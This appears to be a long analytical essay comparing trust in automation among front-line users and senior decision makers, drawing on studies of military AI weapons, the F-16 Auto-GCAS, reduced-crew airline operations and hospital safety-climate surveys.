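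On average, the officers trusted even fully autonomous systems slightly more than they distrusted them, since .5 is neutral on this scale, although Lushenko describes them as skeptical. The gap between .59 and .68 is about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Compared with the lowest level of civilian deaths, the highest reduced trust by .31, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. However, the officers were told how many people would die, which a commander deciding whether to use a real weapon would have to guess.

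*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) found that trust varied little by rank in a sample of nearly 100 officers, which Lushenko attributes to a shared professional culture. But the sample was small and not representative. It was mostly field-grade officers (majors to colonels in the Army), so the finding is poor evidence about whether a sergeant and a general would agree.

The same article describes a more useful comparison from November 2023, when Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become officers. The cadets trusted the AI systems more than their future commanders did, contrary to the usual claim that people lower in the ranks trust them less. They were also more willing to work with inaccurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the success of the mission.

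But neither group had used the systems, which were imaginary, so the groups differed in rank, age and experience of war, not in hands-on use. Most of the officers were between 36 and 55 and had served for decades. They may have seen enough equipment fail in the field to doubt that a new system would work as described, or the cadets may have grown up more comfortable with computers, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

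Other research on cadets adds little about rank or use, because few cadets can have operated autonomous weapons and none has yet had to decide whether to buy one. *What is Human in Judgment?* summarizes work by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow as showing that US cadets trust AI in theory but have a conservative view of how the military should use and oversee it. In Australia, Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt studied officer cadets' attitudes toward working with autonomous weapons in 2019, as Turunen and Keinonen note in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*.

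### Supporting a weapon without trusting it

One war college officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it was a big part of the military's future. This is only one comment, and Lushenko's experiment cannot show how many officers support systems they don't trust, because it measured trust and not support. But the two attitudes are easy to tell apart, since supporting a weapon only means wanting one's own side to have it.

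Turunen and Keinonen found the same combination in a larger group when they surveyed 134 officers taking Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. Most had ten to fifteen years of service. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as people stayed involved in the decisions. They were more guarded about relying directly on an AI system's picture of the battlefield. Many said they could if the system had passed enough tests and they understood how it worked, and many wanted a person to interpret the picture. Others thought they might trust such a system in future but not yet.

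Some of their support came from fear of falling behind. By autumn 2025, most answers opposed limiting AI to routine data collection, because limits would give the advantage to an adversary without them. Lushenko's experiment tested whether the same fear affects trust and found that it did not. Officers trusted a system about equally whether the description said that China, Russia or an American ally had also adopted it. That makes sense, because a rival's adoption of a weapon doesn't show that it works, even if it is a reason to want one.

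If a survey asked commanders whether to buy an autonomous weapon and soldiers whether they would stand next to one, the commanders could sound more confident just because they were asked a different question. Confidence also may not be enough for trust. Macdonald and Schneider could not find the level of confidence in drones that produces trust, perhaps because few of their respondents were that confident.

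### What cadets did with bad advice

Attitudes are also a poor guide to whether people follow a machine's advice. The aircraft experiment at West Point is better evidence because it recorded what people did with the advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets did the same task that members of the public in nine countries had done in 2022. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 of those members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

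| Measure | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |
| Switched answers when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched answers when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment for AI background, skill at the task, age and sex. The cadets also considered whether the adviser had been tested, which the matched public almost ignored. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. Their trust in AI looks well calibrated, at least for automation bias.

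The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. Cadets completed 1,180 trials across the five easier rounds, and had an AI adviser in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 520. The comparison covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of those with an AI adviser, even those where the adviser agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing counts as having rejected right advice. The two groups' nearly equal rates are therefore weak evidence that they were equally averse to algorithms. Whether they were matters because rejecting good information can be just as deadly as accepting bad information. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes dismissed correct data and shot down an Iranian airliner.

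The cadets' advantage does not seem to come from knowing more about AI. They scored higher than the public on the index of AI background, but the index did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The analysis tested only for a straight-line effect, so it could have missed the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn found. Military training or West Point's selection of students may explain the difference. The cadets also answered three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common, and they all attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries.

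West Point cadets are not yet operators, and they had no more practice with this adviser than the other participants. The experiment suggests that some future officers will be harder to mislead than civilians of the same age. It does not show whether that will still be true after they have worked for a year with a system that is nearly always right.

### Soldiers in the field and officials in Washington

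Soldiers disagree widely about lethal autonomous weapons. For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues at the Army center that develops armaments collected answers from more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, after field exercises and online. Some would never use such a weapon, some would accept one if a person gave permission or pulled the trigger, and others would let the AI identify, target and attack by itself. The paper does not report how many soldiers held each view.

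Many of the soldiers' worries, such as battery life, bad weather and lost network connections, would apply to any new equipment. They also doubted that an autonomous weapon could adapt to unexpected events. They expected these weapons to reduce their workload, yet some answers implied that soldiers would have to stay close and watch more carefully than usual to make sure the weapon was working. Respondents wanted the weapons to tell friend from foe with at least 90 percent accuracy, and some wanted no chance of hitting their own side. These demands are not obviously different from that of the war college officer who wanted more than 95 percent accuracy.

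Respondents said they would most need direct experience of the weapon in many difficult conditions, and decision makers felt especially strongly about this. Next came reports from soldiers with such experience. Respondents also wanted results from testers with no stake in the outcome. So at least some of the people who would have to give the orders did not think a manufacturer's figures were enough.

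Officials in Washington don't look uniformly confident either. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, including former assistant secretaries and retired generals, between April and July 2026. Fifty-six percent wanted a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorization. Twenty-six percent thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to notice that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behavior, and 48 percent said this depended entirely on how the system was set up. Yet only 2 percent saw no significant opportunities for AI in the military.

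This sample probably leans toward people who worry about AI. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, and 85 percent of respondents worked on the risks and opportunities of AI. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Some respondents said that national security leaders overestimate AI in some areas but underestimate it in others.

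Some people at the top do sound as confident in AI as is usually claimed. Lushenko quotes an article by Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who imagined soldiers sipping coffee in their offices while an AI system managed robotic war machines. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which states that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI whose goals don't perfectly match its users' goals. But a department can adopt this policy even if many of its officials have doubts, for the same reason that the Finnish officers wanted AI they did not fully trust. Soldiers who think Washington has too much faith in machines may be reacting to its purchases rather than to its officials' beliefs.

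### A unit that stopped questioning its own data

Hands-on use does not always produce doubt. *Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) describes six months in 2007 and 2008 that Lindsay served as a naval reservist at the headquarters of an American special operations task force in Anbar province, Iraq. The unit's work centered on raids by Navy SEALs to kill or capture suspected insurgents. It had no autonomous weapons. People picked the targets using databases, drone video, intercepted phone calls and informants' reports, so the study concerns trust in data systems. It is one participant's account, though it covers more than 200 raids.

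The staff who built the target files had good reasons to be skeptical. They called their diagrams of insurgent networks "hair balls" because they were too tangled to use. Analysts drew the same kinds of links in different ways, and a line marked "associated" could make a delivery boy look like a conspirator. But the SEALs wanted targets, and the support staff, who had lower status, mostly kept their doubts to themselves without being ordered to. Producing a target let them take part in the hunt, and the more work they put into a file, the harder it became to ask whether it named the right person.

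Information about where the data came from also disappeared along the way. Intelligence staff disguised sources to protect them, and analysts copied findings from one program to another without their context. The officers who approved raids saw each target presented as a "bad guy" on a PowerPoint slide. So far, this resembles Collins's idea that distance lends enchantment, because the people furthest from the raw data saw the cleanest version of it. Headquarters sometimes questioned weak intelligence, but it was more likely to stop a raid because of the danger to American personnel.

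But the SEALs were no more skeptical than headquarters. Those who ran informants bristled at any suggestion that their sources might lie, and those who carried out raids disliked the idea that they had risked their lives to detain an innocent man. They had plenty of practice, but it taught them mainly how to conduct raids. When a raid went badly, someone might get hurt, and the unit learned from it, but they got no comparable feedback when they captured the wrong person. The spreadsheet that tracked missions had no column for the target's name, so headquarters could not easily find out how often raids caught the intended person. The names at the top of the target list when Lindsay arrived were still there at the end.

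The certainty trough fits this unit better than a straight-line relationship between distance and confidence. The SEALs were committed users and were confident. Lindsay, one of the doubters, managed relations with local tribes and thought that by then politics mattered more than the raids. He admits that his job biased him too. In MacKenzie's terms, he was closer to the alienated outsiders than to the makers or users of the target files. The support staff fit less neatly, since they made the files and knew their faults but acted as if they believed the files. A survey of their trust in the unit's targeting might have measured their loyalty instead of their doubts.

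### The comparison nobody has made

Lushenko asked future commanders and cadets the same questions, but about imaginary systems. Macdonald and Schneider asked about real aircraft, but did not compare controllers' answers with commanders'. To test the claim, a researcher would have to choose one weapon, such as a particular version of the Reaper with a particular level of automation, and question its crews, the controllers who call on it, the ground commanders who approve its riskiest strikes and the officials who pay for it.

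Researchers would have to ask everyone the same questions about confidence, trust and support. How likely is the weapon to injure friendly troops if it attacks a target 30 meters away from them? Would you call for that attack if the troops were yours? Should the military buy more of these weapons, or let them attack without approval? They could then check the answers to the first question against strike records, if the military had kept more complete records than the task force in Anbar did.

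Anderson and colleagues offered to repeat the controller survey with instructors from across the controllers' community. That would have reached people with much more experience, but still not the commanders or buyers. For weapons that are not yet in service, field exercises are the obvious place to start. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded from their survey that soldiers should be questioned after they have used a specific system, or at least seen it demonstrated, so that they would not have to speculate. If researchers also questioned the visiting generals before and after the exercise, they could see whether watching the weapon for a day changes people's minds in the same direction as using it for a week.

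## Do pilots trust flight automation less than managers do?

There is no good evidence that pilots trust flight automation less than managers do. No published study compares the two groups' trust in the same automation, and evidence from the best-studied system suggests the opposite. Fighter test pilots came to trust a computer that takes control of their aircraft, and they expected some older pilots, including some who had moved into administrative jobs, to be among the last to trust it. Airline pilots mostly reject manufacturers' plans to leave one pilot alone in the cockpit for hours at a time, but Europe's aviation regulator is also unconvinced that the plans are safe enough.

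### A pull-up at the last moment

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, overloaded with tasks or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and compares its projected path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

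Systems before Auto-GCAS only gave warnings, which can't help an unconscious pilot, and pilots tended to switch off systems that gave too many false alarms. Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that the designers of Auto-GCAS ranked avoiding a crash last among their three principles, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way.

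The engineers let pilots decide what counted as getting in the way. In test flights in 1997, pilots flew toward terrain in a range of conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable going further. They then rated their anxiety, which showed the engineers whether the pilots had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers defined a needless pull-up by time, whereas previous designers had used height above the ground. They found that pilots would accept a hard pull-up if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. The same rule should work for any aircraft, because nimble and sluggish aircraft differ mainly in when that last moment comes.

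The rule meant that no warning system could satisfy pilots. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning has to come at least that long before the last moment, at least half a second earlier than pilots would accept. Niedober and colleagues conclude that the recovery had to be automatic. Pilots' dislike of interference therefore led to more autonomy. The rule also left engineers little room for error, since the 1.5 seconds had to cover any inaccuracy in the map, the sensors and the computer's model of the recovery.

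### What the test pilots and engineers thought

*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that between 2012 and 2014, a team led by Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, studied people who had worked on Auto-GCAS. Fifteen engineers answered a survey, and 12 of them gave interviews. Koltai, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had each flown with the system at least once (*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*).

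The researchers asked the engineers and pilots for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in Auto-GCAS, on a scale from 1 to 10. At level 1, a person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. Eighty percent of the engineers and 65 percent of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the person what it did.

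The gap between the groups is too small to mean much. Koltai and colleagues give the pilots' figure as 64 percent, which is consistent with nine pilots out of 14. If one pilot did skip the question, two more votes for level 7 would have almost closed the gap with the engineers. Level 7 was also the engineers' most common guess at the pilots' preference, but only 46 percent of them made it, so Niedober and colleagues are generous in saying that the engineers predicted that preference accurately.

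Pilots who had worked with Auto-GCAS the least chose the lowest levels of automation, which suggests that experience made pilots more willing to give up control. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) found that test pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work in tests and because it flew the same maneuver they would have flown.

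Eleven pilots marked on a graph how their trust had changed as they learned what the system could do. Most trusted it less than they thought it deserved at first, and only slightly less by the end. The engineers' marks followed a similar path. Because each person judged both their own trust and the system's capability, the graphs show that people thought their trust was about right, but not whether it matched how often the system would fail.

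Most of the engineers were flight test engineers but did not fly the aircraft themselves. They said they made up for their limited firsthand experience by being especially meticulous with data, because a test pilot's life depended on their work. Their distance from use made them more careful, perhaps because they were aware of that distance and knew the pilots who would be in danger.

Koltai and colleagues warn that both groups may have been biased in the project's favor because they had spent years on it. The test pilots were close to the system's design as well as its use, so their views can't represent those of an ordinary F-16 pilot who has just learned that a computer may take over the aircraft.

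### Older pilots in senior jobs

The test pilots often contrasted an older "fly-by-the-seat-of-your-pants" generation with a younger "Nintendo" generation that had grown up with automation. Some thought older pilots, whether still flying or in administrative roles, might be the slowest to trust Auto-GCAS. Koltai and colleagues add that most F-16 pilots are fairly young, while most people in decision-making jobs are older pilots.

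If the test pilots were right, some of the people who influence decisions about the system trust it less than the people who fly with it, which is the opposite of the usual claim. But age would explain this equally well as distance. A colonel who learned to fly decades ago may have thousands of hours of experience, mostly in aircraft with less automation. Lushenko's comparison of senior officers with cadets had the same problem.

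The evidence about these senior officers comes secondhand from pilots. Koltai's team did observe older pilots at test pilots' conferences emphasizing that automation cannot replace the pilot. But someone can believe that and still want a computer to pull the aircraft up when the pilot is unconscious.

Officials were reluctant to pay for the system, though not necessarily because they doubted that it worked. Engineers began developing it in 1984, but the Air Force used it only to support other tests until 1997, and it did not reach the F-16 fleet until September 2014. Test pilots said that combat systems often got money before safety systems. Some people in the Air Force also believed that crashes into the ground "weed out the weak". An officer who thinks good pilots don't crash would see no reason to buy the system, however reliable it is. Its supporters responded by presenting it as an advantage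 in combat too.

In May 2003, the secretary of defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents, which helped Auto-GCAS advance. According to a business case prepared in 2005 and 2006, warning systems had not reduced the rate of crashes into terrain, and fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. So at least one very senior decision maker set a goal that favored more automation, while others had spent years funding other things.

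Pilots were not eager at first either. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on aviation accidents, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community". Some of the resistance came from rumor. Koltai's team heard gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, based on crashes of aircraft that did not have it. Some pilots also believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system. A survey that relied on pilots' own accounts would have wrongly counted these pilots as Auto-GCAS users.

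Ho's team studied managers as well as pilots and engineers, so it could have tested whether managers trusted the system more than pilots did. Niedober and colleagues promised a paper on the managers and another comparing all three groups, but neither seems to have appeared. Most questions in the test pilots' online survey were about engineers and managers, but Lyons and colleagues left those answers out of their article. Koltai and colleagues report that most of the pilots had good working relationships with both groups, and that respect for the people who made the system raised some pilots' trust in it before they flew with it.

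### After Auto-GCAS entered service

Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so leaving it on is a choice. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots, who had not necessarily helped develop the system. In the first year of the study, they found that pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately. They again reported only on pilots, as did *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots soon after the system entered service.

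Pilots trusted the system partly because it had saved lives. It received credit for saving its first F-16 in Syria in February 2015, and ASASI's slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in 2017, list four confirmed saves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training maneuver and later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system. Rescues like this are unusually persuasive because the surviving pilot can tell other pilots about them.

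Another reason was that pilots blamed the hardware for the system's faults. They may have been right, but a pilot who always blames the hardware will be slow to notice a software fault.

Experience can also lead to too much trust. Three of the 15 test pilots said that Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one felt more comfortable flying lower because of it. The system was meant for emergencies, and pilots who count on it in combat would give up some of its protection. On the pilot's display, two arrowheads move toward each other as an automatic pull-up approaches. They help the pilot anticipate the pull-up, but they could also show a daring pilot exactly how much lower they can fly before it starts. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Ho and colleagues later found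 that such a cue could change how pilots fly.

Some test pilots emphasized that Auto-GCAS would help other pilots but did not mention that it might help the test pilots themselves. Fighter pilots need great self-confidence, and none takes off expecting to hit the ground. A pilot can therefore trust the system completely and still see no personal need for it, just as an official can believe it works and still decline to fund it.

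### Where a test pilot and a test engineer can disagree

A small study of another aircraft suggests why pilots and engineers might react differently to the same automation. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) covers about 200 hours of tests on a two-seat airplane that can fly with or without a pilot aboard. Ribbit, a Canadian company, was developing software to fly it from gate to gate. Three test engineers and two test pilots reviewed cockpit videos and flight data from 2021 to 2023. They estimated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software at each moment and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control, which was their threshold. They took over when the threshold exceeded their trust.

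On the ground, the software accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would. The engineers saw it working as designed, but a test pilot sometimes lost patience and taxied the plane by hand. Someone counting these interventions could easily mistake impatience for doubt about safety.

The pilots' threshold for trusting the software rose during takeoff, when they kept a hand over the switch that turned it off. If the nose dipped just after takeoff, they felt stressed and trusted the software less, even when the movement was safe. Their trust grew slowly during cruise because the software flew more smoothly and precisely than they did. But in tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft to measure its stability, they accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying themselves, although they knew the software had finer control. The threshold was highest during landing.

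Five people are far too few to show that pilots have higher thresholds than engineers, and Wang and colleagues did not compare the two groups systematically. The participants also reconstructed their trust from recordings, sometimes long after the flights, and five of the paper's seven authors worked for Ribbit. But a pilot's trust plausibly changes a great deal during one flight. If so, a single rating of an autopilot from each pilot could hide differences larger than those between pilots and managers.

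### The plan to let one airline pilot sleep

Early airliners had as many as five people in the cockpit, including a navigator, a flight engineer and a radio operator. Automation and better equipment have reduced the crew to two pilots, and some manufacturers want to go further. In extended minimum crew operations, two pilots would still be aboard, but one could sleep while the other flew alone at cruising altitude. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the entire route.

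Long flights now often carry three or four pilots so that two can always be in the cockpit. In June 2021, Arab News carried a Reuters report that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on a plan to let two pilots take turns resting on such flights (*Cathay working with Airbus on single-pilot system for long-haul flights*, 2021). They aimed to start in 2025 with the Airbus A350. Cathay told reporters that it was working with Airbus on the idea but had not committed to it (Thomas, *Cathay and Airbus working on single pilot ops for long-haul cruise*, 2021).

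Patrick Ky, then head of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), did not find the idea of a single pilot in the cockpit far-fetched. FLYING's *Cathay Pacific Aims for a Single Pilot in the A350 Cockpit* reported his comment that on long flights "there's very little happening in the cockpit" at cruising altitude. On its own, this seems to fit the usual claim that people further from hands-on use are more confident in automation, since a senior official saw less need for a second pilot than pilots do.

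But after several years of research, EASA concluded in 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise was as safe as flying with two, at least in current cockpits. The agency's contractors had run experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and reviewed the medical literature. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes several problems that automation had not solved.

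| Problem | What the contractors found |
|---|---|
| The lone pilot becomes ill or loses consciousness | In one simulation, a second pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. Existing sensors are less reliable, especially for subtle problems. |
| The sleeping pilot has to help in an emergency | Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. |
| The lone pilot makes a mistake | In a simulator, one pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot returned. |
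| The lone pilot needs the toilet | Healthy pilots go about every two hours. The experiments used shifts of two and a half hours, and a lone pilot would have to stay strapped in. |

Almost all the pilots in one experiment worried about having nobody to check their work while the other pilot rested. Many also found it hard to follow a rule that a pilot who had just woken up must stay out of decisions for 15 minutes. They thought it especially unrealistic to expect a captain to sit and watch during an emergency. In another experiment, crews whose rest period had been cut short handled an engine fire as well as other crews did, which gives more support to letting one pilot rest while the other flies alone. However, few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

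EASA's conclusion does not mean the plan is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the contractors details of the systems that would help pilots hand over control, so Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well they would work. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) notes that EASA had already indicated that any such plan would need cockpit changes. The agency now wants manufacturers to develop better cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, and will reconsider smaller crews only if experience shows that the technology makes flying safer.

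In this dispute, the regulator's final position was closer to the pilots' than to the manufacturers'. The manufacturers were the most confident, contrary to what the certainty trough predicts, but a company selling a product may express more confidence than its engineers feel.

### Are pilots protecting their jobs?

Flying with fewer pilots could threaten pilots' jobs, so they have a reason to oppose it whatever they think of the technology. Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026), in *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, tried to separate job concerns from distrust of the technology in an online survey of 125 active, former and trainee commercial pilots. Eighty-one percent rejected reduced crews. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.12 for letting one pilot rest during cruise and 1.59 for having only one pilot throughout the flight.

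Pilots who felt less secure in their jobs were not significantly more opposed. The correlation between job insecurity and acceptance was −0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Kranich and colleagues conclude that pilots' views mainly reflect concern about safety rather than their careers. The low correlation is some evidence against the idea that pilots are only protecting their jobs, but it is weaker than it looks. With 125 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.25 and 0.10. The survey also did not measure job insecurity very consistently, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. And pilots who feel secure in their own jobs may still want to protect the profession.

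Older pilots were less accepting, with a correlation of −0.21, which fits what the test pilots said about older colleagues. Flight experience had no significant relationship with acceptance. Since older pilots usually have more experience, this makes it less likely that experience explains the age difference, though the survey was too small to rule it out.

Pilots who trusted automation more were more willing to accept smaller crews, but the correlation was only 0.32, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Many respondents said that automation was valuable but could not replace a second pilot. IFALPA, an international federation of pilots' associations, similarly told the UN's aviation agency that automation can add to the safety provided by two pilots but can't make up for losing one of them. Opposing smaller crews is therefore a poor measure of distrust in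 automation, because a pilot may think the autopilot is excellent and still want a second person there to notice a medical emergency such as a stroke.

Unions often make arguments about safety and staffing together. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign by pilots' unions to keep at least two pilots in the cockpit of every passenger aircraft. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes a union leader who links the plan to allow fewer pilots to shortages of flight attendants, ground crew and air traffic controllers. These arguments may be sincere, since staff shortages can make flying more dangerous, but unions would have reason to make them even if the plan were safe.

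The number of pilot jobs at risk depends partly on limits on working hours. Airlines could save money if regulators let two pilots fly routes that now need three or four. Rutten and colleagues assumed that regulators would not relax those limits, so they expected little economic benefit. If so, fewer pilot jobs would be at risk, but airlines would also have less reason to want the change.

EASA's findings are better evidence for the pilots' safety concerns than anything unions say, though they are not entirely independent of pilots. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists pilots' associations, manufacturers and airlines among the groups that advised the project. It also calls the subject "very sensitive" and describes growing attention from unions. Aviation doctors have raised their own medical concerns, but *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations*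 (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) is not fully independent either, because Simons also worked on EASA's project. Still, pilots' fear of losing work does not cause the grogginess people feel when they wake up.

Fighter pilots accepted Auto-GCAS even though it could take control without their permission, but it did not threaten their jobs and might save their lives. The contrast with airline pilots fits both explanations of their opposition, since removing a second pilot threatens jobs and also removes a backup. A better test would be to ask pilots about the same plan twice, once with a guarantee that airlines would employ as many pilots as before. If most still objected, job protection would be a less convincing explanation.

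### What the Boeing panel found

Managers and staff can also disagree about how seriously their company takes safety. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety practices. The panel reviewed company documents, surveys and more than 250 interviews, and in February 2024 it reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture. Some employees were reluctant to report safety concerns because they feared retaliation, a problem that confidential reporting systems for pilots are meant to avoid.

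This evidence, like surveys comparing naval aviators with hospital staff, concerns safety climate rather than trust in automation. The panel did not ask managers and employees how likely a particular flight control system was to fail.

Safety climate can affect trust, however. If engineers are afraid to report faults, managers may trust a system because they have never heard about its problems. Feynman suspected something similar at NASA. To show that this happened at Boeing, researchers would have to find out what engineers knew about a particular system and what the managers who approved it had heard.

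## Do bedside clinicians see more risk in medical AI than hospital managers do?

Nurses and doctors usually see more risk in their hospitals than senior managers do, but nobody seems to have tested whether they also see more risk in medical AI. A test would need to survey all three groups with the same questions about the same AI tool. Researchers have asked all three about safety in general, measured how well some AI alarms work, and watched clinicians use AI at two hospitals. At one of them, the nurses who ran an AI alarm had to win over doctors who were suspicious of it.

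### Safety surveys that covered every rank

In 2001, researchers from Stanford University and the veterans' hospital system in Palo Alto sent a safety survey to staff at 15 California hospitals, including all the senior executives. Nearly half replied. The researchers counted an answer as "problematic" if it suggested a weak safety culture, such as agreeing that people who report a safety problem will suffer for it. Singer (2003) reports in *Stanford-VA Palo Alto Survey Examines Health Care Workers’ Attitudes Toward Safety* that 18 percent of answers were problematic. People who study organizations that do dangerous work and have good safety records start to worry at about 10 percent.

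Senior managers were almost always more positive than front-line workers. Front-line workers were more than twice as likely to feel that nobody rewarded them for acting quickly when they spotted a serious mistake, and almost twice as likely to think that senior managers did not clearly understand the risks of patient care. Nurses were the most negative of the clinicians.

A larger survey found a similar gap. *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* covers a random sample of staff at 92 hospitals, 18,361 of whom responded in 2004 and 2005. The share of problematic answers was 4.8 percentage points higher among front-line workers than among senior managers, or 1.4 times as high. This implies rates of roughly 17 percent for front-line workers and 12 percent for senior managers, with supervisors at about 15 percent. The gap is consistent but not large.

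These surveys are better evidence about rank than most surveys of AI at work because everyone answered the same questions at about the same time. The analysis of the 92 hospitals also compared people within the same hospital, so the gap can't have arisen just because the managers who replied worked at safer hospitals.

However, a survey item can refer to different things for people of different ranks. In *Differences between professionals' views on patient safety culture*, managers gave an average score of 4.26 to the statement that "my manager" seriously considers staff suggestions about safety, compared with 3.58 for registered nurses and 3.48 for practical nurses. But nurses and managers report to different people, so they were not rating the same manager. Managers also rated hospital management's support for safety more highly than practical nurses did (3.91 to 3.21), but they were partly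 rating themselves. The survey included only 23 managers.

The American surveys have the same weakness, since senior managers asked whether senior managers understand the risks are not neutral. Questions about AI would partly avoid this problem, because hospitals usually buy their AI from outside suppliers, but the executive who chose the product might still be defensive about it.

### Is it rank or clinical work?

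The California survey came close to comparing managers who do clinical work with managers who don't. Clinicians were more negative than non-clinicians, whether or not they were managers. Senior managers who were clinicians answered more like other clinicians than like non-clinician senior managers.

This is some of the best support for the idea that hands-on work matters apart from rank. But the survey classified people by profession, not by how much hands-on work they did. A nursing director who last worked a shift ten years ago would count as a clinician, so the difference may come from clinical training or loyalty to a profession.

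In the survey of 92 hospitals, the gap between senior managers and front-line workers was larger for nurses than for other professions and smaller for physicians. Perhaps doctors are more likely than nurses to keep seeing patients after they become managers, but the survey did not test this. Doctors also have more power than nurses to get a problem fixed, which might make them less pessimistic at any rank.

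The gap is less consistent in China. In *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*, 10.2 percent of physicians' answers were problematic, compared with 7.5 percent of managers', after adjustment for other differences between the two groups. In *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China*, managers were only slightly more positive overall, and they were more negative on some topics, including psychological safety (roughly, whether people feel able to speak up). On that topic, 11.4 percent of managers' answers were problematic, compared with 7 percent for physicians and 6.5 percent for nurses, possibly because managers have more reason than nurses to know what happens to people who speak up.

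Front-line workers also seem to have the more informative view of their hospital. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* compares survey answers from 91 hospitals with how often their patients suffered certain kinds of avoidable harm. Hospitals where front-line staff reported a better safety climate had less of this harm, but senior managers' opinions did not predict it. One reason may be that a hospital has few senior managers, so their average opinion is a noisier measure than that of the much larger front-line staff. Even so, a board would have learned more about its hospital's safety from front-line staff than from senior managers.

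### Why naval aviators were more positive

The Stanford team also compared its hospitals with US naval aviation, where mistakes are just as deadly. *Differences in Safety Climate between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators* (2003) uses both groups' answers to 23 closely matched questions. The naval respondents came from 226 squadrons.

| Group | Problematic answers |
|---|---|
| Naval aviators | 5.6% |
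| All hospital personnel | 17.5% |
| Hospital personnel in high-hazard areas, such as emergency departments and operating rooms | 20.9% |

On some questions, hospital workers gave problematic answers up to 12 times as often as aviators. The Navy's response rate was much higher, at 85 percent, so the two samples are not equally representative. In the hospitals, people who replied to the first mailing were more critical than those who replied to the third, which suggests that people who never replied might have been even less critical. Their absence could explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain a threefold one. Another comparison, in about 2007, used different hospitals and squadrons and again found safety climate about three times better among naval aviators.

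Working closely with danger does not always make people pessimistic about safety. Naval aviators were far more positive than hospital staff, including those whose work most resembled theirs, so the organization seems to matter more than the danger. But this comparison does not show whether views differ by rank, because it does not include the admirals above the squadrons.

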